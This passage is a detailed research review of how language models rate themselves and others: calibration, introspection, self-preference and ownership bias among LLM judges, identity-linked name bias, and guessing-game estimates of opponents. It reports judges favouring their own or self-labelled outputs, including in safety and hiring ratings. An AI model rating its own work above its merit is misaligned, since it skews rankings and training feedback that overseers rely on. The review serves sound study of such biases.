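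Asking models about themselves rather than about AI in general consistently changed the level of their answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the models put their own rates 15 percentage points below those of AI in general when they saw only a description. For exam accuracy, they put themselves 7 points above AI in general, or 2 points above after seeing the questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. It also doesn't establish overplacement, because "AI in general" has no score of its own, and these models may be better than whatever they take the phrase to mean.

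### The Dunning-Kruger pattern in code models

If models judge difficulty similarly and their readiness to say yes depends little on their ability, weak models should overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports this pattern in six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was also greatest in languages where accuracy was low, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon.

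The pattern across languages is another case of the hard-easy effect. Both this pattern and the one across models can arise from a form of regression to the mean, because confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so neither has to mean that weak models are unusually bad at judging themselves.

The study mentions regression to the mean as a possible explanation but does not estimate how much of the pattern it explains. Chance in the choice of questions probably explains little. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, so the standard error of measured accuracy is at most 1.6 points. For Ceylon, which had 90 questions, it could be about 5. The loose relationship between confidence and accuracy could explain much more of the pattern, possibly all of it. To remove the effect of chance, researchers could use half of the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence.

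One of the study's measures may also create the pattern artificially. Besides asking for confidence scores, the researchers had each model compare questions and say which it was surer of answering. They converted these choices into ratings, the way chess ratings are calculated from game results, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These comparisons show only how a model ranks the questions by confidence. A model that gets 20% right and one that gets 90% right could have the same average rating, which would make the weak one look overconfident and the strong one underconfident.

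The study's main correlations are also poor evidence. Its measure of "overestimation" is the confidence score minus this relative rating, not confidence minus accuracy. This measure rises with accuracy, whereas under the Dunning-Kruger effect overestimation should fall. The table gives identical correlations and p-values for models and for languages, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. Six models could not produce a value that small, because two random rankings of six items agree perfectly by chance once in 720 times.

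### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Moran and Whiting cite an earlier, more optimistic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found large models reasonably well calibrated overall. But a model can be well calibrated without knowing anything specific to itself. If models in general get 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, a typical model can be perfectly calibrated by giving those two figures as its confidence, and the same figures would be just as accurate for any other typical model.

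Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Looking Inward* by training models to predict properties of their own replies and comparing them with other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The models were better at predicting themselves, and the researchers concluded that a model has privileged access to information about itself. The comparison is a good test of that claim, but the strength of the evidence depends on how well the other models learned from a limited set of examples.

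Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models, which learned to predict features of a single reply, such as its second word. The table compares this result with the correlation between the models' self-reports and their measured behaviour across situations.

| Model | Single replies predicted correctly, before and after training | Score for always guessing the commonest answer | Self-report correlation, before and after |
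|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training greatly improved predictions of single replies but had little effect on broader self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, it computes much of what it needs to predict its next reply, but no single computation contains its average behaviour over many situations. They have not tested this explanation directly. These figures also do not test the main claim of Binder and colleagues, because they do not include an outside model's predictions.

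Models may also have information about their chances that they fail to use. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would be right from features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as its length and the number of hedging words. On contract questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash's own forecasts. With features of the question alone, the AUROC was 0.66, so some of the improvement came from learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong. The rest of the improvement suggests that the explanation contained signs of a likely error that the model didn't use in its final yes-or-no forecast.

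More direct evidence comes from Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic, who reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models have some ability to detect their own internal states, and that more capable models are better at it. Blandfort and Pawar found no such trend in models' reports about their behaviour. On the four evaluations they used for this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage for frontier models remains possible.

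## How models judge their own outputs against those of others

A model with no special knowledge of its own abilities can still overrate its own work when comparing it with a rival's. To test for this, researchers give a judge model a question and two anonymous answers, one of which the judge wrote, and ask which is better. Many judges favour the first answer or the last, so researchers usually ask twice and swap the order. Developers use such judges to rank models and provide feedback in training, so a judge that favours its own answers could distort both.

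Self-preference means rating one's own output above another's by more than its quality warrants. It is hard to identify because a strong model may choose its own answers when they are in fact better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. The more accurate a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of this preference was justified in the strongest models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices in favour of itself were correct.

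### The DBG score

On open-ended tasks, no program can check which answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge with a panel of three other models, whose majority vote they treated as the "gold" judgment. The DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold one:

DBG score = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the panel prefers that answer

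Suppose a model prefers its own answer to a rival's in 65 of 100 comparisons, 15 points above an even split. If the panel prefers the model's answer in 60 of the same comparisons, quality accounts for 10 of those 15 points, and the DBG score is 65 − 60 = 5 points.

Correcting for the panel's preferences can turn a model's apparent slight bias towards itself into a negative score. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2.

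The DBG score depends on the accuracy of the panel, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the panel preferred one model's answers 66% of the time and human annotators preferred them 63% of the time, but the two agreed on only 74 of the pairs. A DBG score of two or three points could easily come from errors in the panel's votes.

DBG scores are also hard to compare between strong and weak models. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the chance that a judge prefers its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap, b is the bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A bias of 0.2 raises that chance by 5 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but by only 1.3 points when the judge's answer is good enough to win 92% of the time without bias (δ = 2.5). The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a DBG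 score of 0.6, but it won 92% of the panel's votes and so had little room to overrate itself.

### Recognition, familiarity and style

One early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 disproportionately favoured their own summaries. When they fine-tuned models to become better or worse at telling their own text from other text, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion.

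The correlation does not prove that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly. It would then prefer its own text even without recognising it. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text may also change how it judges text in other ways.

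Another explanation is that judges prefer familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word of a text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that judges in effect treat likely text as good text. Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that some judges also favour answers from related or similarly behaving models. A preference for familiar wording would explain this better than recognition does, unless a judge mistakes those models' text for its own.

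*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested familiarity without using text the models had written. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Their choices differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same models then rated all 300 selections without being told which model had made each one.

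Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average rating than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges whose ratings varied little, with at least 81% falling on two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

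They take this as evidence that familiarity does not explain self-preference, since each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the same result would be expected if familiar wording causes self-preference, because the experiment removed all differences in wording. The result does suggest that models do not favour their own choices merely because those choices match their tastes.

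Style is a related explanation that researchers can test more directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judges saw them. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B base model. Giving both answers the same style therefore seems to reduce the bias considerably. However, a rewrite by a stronger model may also make the two answers more equal in quality, which alone would lower the DBG score of a judge that was partly guessing.

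### Whether the judges are narcissists or just wrong

A model that judges at random can appear strongly biased toward its own answers. If a good judge would prefer its answers only 8% of the time, choosing at random gives it a DBG score of 42 (50 minus 8). Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, scored 41.7 against Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1, which could mean that larger models are less biased or only that they guess less.

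*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) addresses this problem. It begins with harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own answer although the other one is better. The judge answered these questions badly and presumably found them hard, so it may also be unable to recognise a good answer to them. It may then vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it, and if that answer happens to be its own, researchers count the vote as self-preference.

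To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model. The judge now had no answer of its own to prefer. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two tests:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own losing answer − chance of choosing another model's losing answer

The table shows some of their results. The middle column of figures follows from the other two by subtraction.

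| Judge | Task | Chose own losing answer | Chose others' losing answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
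| GPT-4 | Summarising CNN news | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose almost at random and showed no sign of favouring its own outputs. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own losing summaries than other models' losing summaries. This undermines the earlier finding by Panickssery and colleagues, because the test repeated their summarising experiment with the new control.

In 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, judges voted for other models' losing answers often enough to account for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With that share removed, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The judges were also about as uncertain when voting on their own losing answers as on those of other models, and the two levels of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.85.

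The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence against self-preference than it appears. The raw measure counts every vote for one's own losing answer as bias, so an unbiased judge that sometimes makes mistakes would also have a high raw score, and the control would remove all of it. The average also lets opposite biases cancel. On mathematics, the average fell by 98.8%, partly because several judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, while Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own by 20 points. That last figure comes from only 20 problems, but large models had sizeable biases on general knowledge too. Roytburg and colleagues say they do not dispute that self-preference exists.

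The remaining bias might still be ordinary error. A model has already failed to catch the mistake in its own wrong answer, but it may easily catch another model's. This could explain why Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one 86% of the time in mathematics, as Chen, Wei and colleagues found. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so a shared mistake probably does not explain all of the remaining bias. However, the same wrong answer can come from different reasoning, and a judge may be more likely to accept its own.

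Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict makes models less biased toward their own outputs. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Using the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent and that Qwen models often became more biased.

### Judges that underrate themselves

Judges also differ widely, which averages don't show. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 judges on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. The table shows five of the judges.

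| Judge | Chose own answer in both orders | Baseline | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had no significant bias. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, hardly ever chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped, so its lack of bias does not make it a good judge. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

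The baseline cannot fully remove the effect of a judge's general style preferences, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue, because it averages over many pairs of other models' answers. If a judge prefers short answers and also writes them, it will choose its own unusually often, while the baseline hardly changes. The answers may also have differed in quality. The two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than the 0.25 points that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have chosen other models' answers because they met its standards better, rather than because it underrated its own.

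*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that some judges favored themselves and others underrated themselves. It compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating the other judges gave it. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. Like chess ratings, these ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so the percentages show the direction of the bias better than its size.

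In the blind test by Chae and colleagues, self-preference averaged close to zero but varied considerably between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge its own degree of self-preference, the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on which quality was being rated. It is therefore too simple to say that models in general favour their own work. A panel that is fair on average could still contain judges with strong biases in opposite directions.

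### Bias towards one's own name

In all of these tests, the model cannot see who wrote the answers. A model may also favour anything that carries its name, even if it did not produce it. Lehr and colleagues studied this in 72 experiments with eight models. In the main task, a model received a list of good words such as "wonderful" and bad words such as "terrible" and had to put one of two model names beside each word.

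Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured their own names on the companies' public websites, where 87% to 98% of their choices matched a preference for themselves. But GPT-4o's preference disappeared when they tested it through its programming interface, where the figures were 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

The likely reason is that the websites give a model hidden instructions stating what it is, while the programming interface does not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when asked through this interface which version of Claude they were. Lehr and colleagues could therefore give the models true or false identities with a single line of instructions. The table shows how often the models' choices favoured their real name.

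| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference mostly followed the assigned identity. It even followed "Kingo", the name of a model Lehr and colleagues had invented, so the models were not simply repeating favourable things they had learned about themselves in training.

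The false identities also affected practical judgments, though less strongly. When GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale, it scored a GPT-powered version 0.15 points above a Gemini-powered one if told that it was ChatGPT, but scored the Gemini-powered version 0.55 points higher if told that it was Gemini. Across all such tests, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases.

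The models may only have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out by also telling them to be neutral and unbiased, which made little difference. They also found that telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning the name was not enough. But a model can follow an instruction to be neutral while still playing the part of ChatGPT, so these checks do not fully exclude role-play. The near-total preferences in the word task also do not necessarily show a strong bias, because each word required a choice between two names, and a slight but consistent leaning could produce a score close to 100%.

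### What a label does to the same work

A model's real name conveys its reputation as well as its identity. According to Chae and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues found that the label "Claude" raised ratings from several judges, not just Claude. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues therefore avoided names and told judges only that a set of story elements was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Each judge rated pairs made up of one of its own selections and one from another model, matched because the judge had earlier given them similar scores.

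Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when they were labelled as the judge's own than when the same selections were labelled as another model's. The selection's true source had no significant effect. Because the judges had already rated everything without labels, Chae and colleagues could also tell whether the labels had raised the ratings of selections presented as the judge's own or lowered the ratings of those presented as another model's. The table gives the change from the unlabelled rating for five judges.

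| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both favoured work they took to be their own. Opus overrated that work, while GPT-5.5 marked down work it attributed to others. Six of the ten judges did both. A single figure for the gap between a judge's ratings of its own and others' work would not separate these two effects, and the same problem arises with overplacement.

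A judge's bias can also lower its ratings of work labelled as its own. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, an "own" label raised ratings for novelty by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale and overall ratings by 0.20, but lowered ratings for feasibility by 0.12. These effects are small, and the experiment provides no evidence about tasks with answers that a judge can check.

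### Ownership bias and how to reduce it

In a chat, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies, so an answer can be presented as the model's own without a label. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears in the model's own reply than when it comes from the user. The main experiment gave six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families general-knowledge questions with four options and asked how likely each option was to be correct.

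The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the reply "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the models chose from labels ranging from "very low" to "very high". The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

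The bias ranged widely when models gave their confidence as a percentage, from 1.5 points more confidence in their "own" answers for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. A smaller test found differences of 8 to 22 points in GPT-5.2, so the bias is not limited to open-weight models. It also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without a list of options.

The study suggests that a model implicitly trusts an answer in its own reply because it would not have given that answer without good reason. This would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers inserted all four options into its replies, including the three wrong ones. The HaluEval test described earlier also presented supplied answers as the model's own, but did not compare them with answers from a user, so it cannot show how much of the models' confidence came from this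 framing.

A possible correction for this bias is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiment, this reduced the average calibration error by 10, 18 and 26 points for the three ways of asking. It requires only a change to the prompt, with no retraining.

Presenting the options as the user's does not remove overconfidence, though. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. On average, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Because three-quarters of the options were wrong, anything that lowered confidence would also have improved calibration here. The models did show some sign of better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the options appeared as the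 user's. They gave one group of wrong answers almost no confidence in that case, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own.

Anonymous comparisons cannot detect ownership bias, because the judge sees both answers in the same user message. In a debate or negotiation, a model normally sees its own arguments in its replies and its opponent's in the user's messages. A model that shows no bias in anonymous comparisons could therefore still overrate its own arguments. The study did not test this, since it used only questions with known answers and did not include arguments against an opponent.

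## How models estimate the ability of their opponents

A player in a contest often has to estimate its opponent's ability because, unlike a judge comparing two answers, it must act before seeing what the opponent can do. Economists have used a simple number game to study these estimates in people for about thirty years, and several research teams have now given the same game to language models.

### What a guess reveals

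In a game that economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose.

A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason this far should guess 22. Each further step lowers the guess by a third:

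guess after k steps = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

The guesses run 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on towards 0. Everyone guessing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can do better by switching to another number.

Against people, 0 is usually a bad guess. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, students guessed 36.7 on average, so the winning number was about 24.5. To win, a player has to judge correctly how far the others will reason, and reasoning further than that does not help.

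One can also work backwards from a guess to what the player expected of the others:

expected average = guess ÷ (2/3)

A player who guesses 20 acts as if the others will average 30. The lower the guess, the more reasoning the player expects from its opponents. The formula ignores the effect of the player's own guess on the average, which is small in a large group.

The method does not work with two players, because the lower number then always wins. A guess of 0 cannot lose, so a higher guess suggests a mistake about the game rather than a belief about the opponent.

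### Models against people

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, repeated 16 human experiments of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. For each experiment, they described the original participants to each model as its opponents and asked it 50 times for a number and an explanation. The models mostly guessed lower than the people had. The researchers conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

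HSE University in Russia went further in its press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026), claiming that models often play "too smart" and lose. The researchers did not count wins, so the paper does not test this. A guess below the human average is also not necessarily too low, because Nagel's students guessed well above the winning number, as if they expected an average of 55.

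The table compares the models' average guesses with the winning number in the four experiments that had 18 players and a published human average. The winning number is the human average multiplied by the fraction used in the game, which was one half in the first experiment.

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
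|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the 20 model averages are below the winning number and nine are above it. All five models expected too much reasoning from the students in the second experiment. Llama expected too much from every group, but the other four models expected too little from the first-year economics students.

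All five models guessed higher against the first-year economics students than against the students of various subjects in the second experiment, so they expected less reasoning from the first-years. The real first-years had guessed lower than the other students. The two groups took part in different experiments, so other differences may explain the human averages. Even so, the models seem to have relied on a stereotype of first-year students that did not fit this group.

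Models respond to descriptions of their opponents. In the two-thirds game, Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test and 24.9 against people with low scores. The test measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. GPT-4o mini hardly distinguished between the two groups, guessing 19.4 and 23.9.

The opponents may not account for all of these differences, because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as they did. A model facing low scorers may have guessed higher because it was playing the role of a low scorer itself. Alekseenko and colleagues ran a second version that stated the model's own low score. All five models then guessed higher in both games against low scorers, and Llama's guess in the two-thirds game rose from 23.1 to 33.4.

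Rewording the prompt could also change the result. GPT-4o mini guessed 22.2 against the students in the second experiment, but 33.5 when the researchers replaced parts of the prompt with synonyms. If each guess was two-thirds of the average expected from the students, those averages were about 33 and 50.

### When a guess reflects the player's own limits

A high guess may only mean that a model cannot work out a better one. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes. Against the same students, the smallest (1 billion parameters) guessed 53 on average, and the largest (405 billion) guessed 17.7. The small model probably picked a number near the middle rather than expecting the students to average 80, as the formula implies. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* similarly reports models that took no more than one step of reasoning, fewer than people usually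 take.

All the models made the same mistake in the two-player games. None of their 500 answers explained that a guess of 0 cannot lose. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. In the original experiment, 10% of the students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0.

A low guess can also come from a memorised solution. Most of Llama 4 Maverick's explanations either stated that everyone should choose 0 or reasoned all the way down to 0. Its guess was nearly the same whether its opponents were ordinary students or game theorists, which suggests that it was often solving the textbook problem rather than predicting what those people would do.

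Models can also lose because their plans are too simple. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the entrant with more trips to a state won it. Any fixed plan loses to some other plan, so success depends on anticipating what opponents will do. Over 200 people entered. When models joined the second tournament, people still took all the top ten places, and the models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped than people's. People hardly changed their plans when models joined, so they seem to have paid little attention to who their opponents were.

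### Humans, other AIs and "AIs like you"

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used the two-thirds guessing game to compare models' views of people with their views of other models. In the study, 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played against three kinds of opponent: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total. The table shows the median guesses of seven models.

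| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

Kim classified 21 of the models as "self-aware" because they distinguished between the opponents in the expected order. Kim concluded that these models rank themselves as most rational, then other AIs, then humans.

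All 21 models guessed lower against other AIs than against humans, although this was one of the criteria for choosing them. Of the 28 models before that selection, 23 did so by a statistically significant amount. This doesn't show that the models underrate people, because people do stop reasoning well before 0. A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, which is between the averages of Nagel's students and the game theory audience.

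In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), human participants in a paid laboratory experiment also guessed lower against language models than against other people. Those who chose 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and an expectation that the models would cooperate. Since these participants guessed lower against AIs without ranking their own kind first, a model's lower guesses against AIs are not in themselves a sign of self-regard.

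The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. By Kim's count, only eight of the 21 models had a lower median guess against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. The published results show a ninth, Claude Opus 4.1, with a difference of 0.25. The other twelve had a median of 0 against both groups and could not go lower, a limitation that Kim acknowledges. Average guesses were lower against similar AIs for 20 of the 21 models, but often only slightly. GPT-5, for example, averaged 0.42 against other AIs and 0.01 against similar ones.

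The way Kim selected the models also favours this conclusion. Kim did not classify a model as self-aware if its median guess was higher against AIs "like you" than against other AIs, which excluded Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Among the 21 models that qualified, the median guess fell by an average of 1.15 points from other AIs to similar ones. Across all 28, it fell by only 0.45 points, mostly because Flash-Lite's guess rose by a large amount.

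A model may guess lower against similar AIs because it is surer that they will follow the same argument, not because it has a higher opinion of its own reasoning. Suppose a model would guess 22 against strangers because it expects them to guess 33. If the other players are like the model, it should expect them to guess 22 too, which makes 15 a better guess. They can also work this out, so 15 is too high, and repeating the argument leads down to 0.

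These guesses suggest that the models overrated other AIs, if anything. Kim did not score the guesses against real opponents, but the published averages give a rough estimate of the winning number if the models had played each other. The 28 models averaged 8.6 against other AIs, so the winning number would have been about 5.8, or about 3.3 among the 21 alone. The twelve models that usually guessed 0 expected more reasoning from their rivals than those rivals showed.

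### Why a persona is a weak stand-in for a rival

Xu and colleagues, whose role-play experiment the first section introduced, tried to measure how well models expect an opponent to score on a test, which the guessing game does not cover. They used science questions at high school, college and expert level, in groups of ten. A model first estimated how many it could answer itself. It then read that "A" was an expert or a layman in the subject and estimated how many A could answer. Models also made this estimate for a randomly chosen person.

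Each opponent's actual score came from the same model playing the role of an expert, a layman or a random person, which hardly changed its accuracy. All three models in the study overrated the expert by more than they overrated themselves, and rated the layman too low relative to themselves. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o also rated the random person too low, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates of the random person were fairly balanced.

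A model playing a layman still has the same knowledge, so a reasonable forecast for a real layman will look like an error when compared with the model's score in that role. Suppose a model predicts that it will answer six of ten questions correctly and that a layman will answer three. If it gets six right both as itself and as the layman, its overplacement relative to the layman, by Moore and Healy's measure, is (6 − 3) − (6 − 6) = 3 questions. The overplacement would be zero if the comparison used a real layman who got three right.

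The experiment therefore shows that models expect experts to know more than laymen, but it does not show whether the models overrate or underrate either group. To find that out, researchers would need the scores of real experts and laymen, or of another model.

### Judging other models directly

In Blandfort and Pawar's preliminary tests with named rivals, when models had seen the exam questions, their predictions of a rival's results matched their own results better than the rival's. If this holds more generally, a model may overrate rivals on subjects where it does well and underrate them on subjects where it does poorly.

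Models can learn more about each other from examples of their work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, October 2026) tested whether a judge can tell which of two models is more capable when both have solved the same problem correctly. The judge read the full record of each model's work, including any reasoning and tool use.

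The researchers converted the judge's comparisons into ability scores, using seven or eight models from the previous six months whose abilities they already knew. They checked the scores against each new model's results on harder tasks that the judge had not seen. Over 16 models and four fields, the scores had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The judge's estimates were typically off by about 0.5 units of ability, and the baseline's by about 1.2.

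When a judge rated one record at a time instead of comparing two, the error was 1.01, not reliably better than using the older models' average. Removing the models' reasoning from the records roughly tripled the error in coding and science and nearly quadrupled it in cybersecurity. An opponent in a real contest usually won't reveal its reasoning, but on coding tasks the judge was still more accurate than the average-based estimate for six commercial models with hidden reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

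These judges compared other models with each other, had no stake in the result, and were not estimating their own chances. The experiment therefore shows that models can recognise ability from good evidence, but it does not show that they judge a rival fairly.

### Outdated beliefs about newer models

A model learns about its competitors mainly from its training text, which ends before many of them are released. It may therefore expect an opponent to perform like older models. When Lehr and colleagues asked models about their version of Claude, the models named Claude 2.0, although the study included Claude Sonnet 4. This is weak evidence, because a model can name an old version without underestimating a new one.

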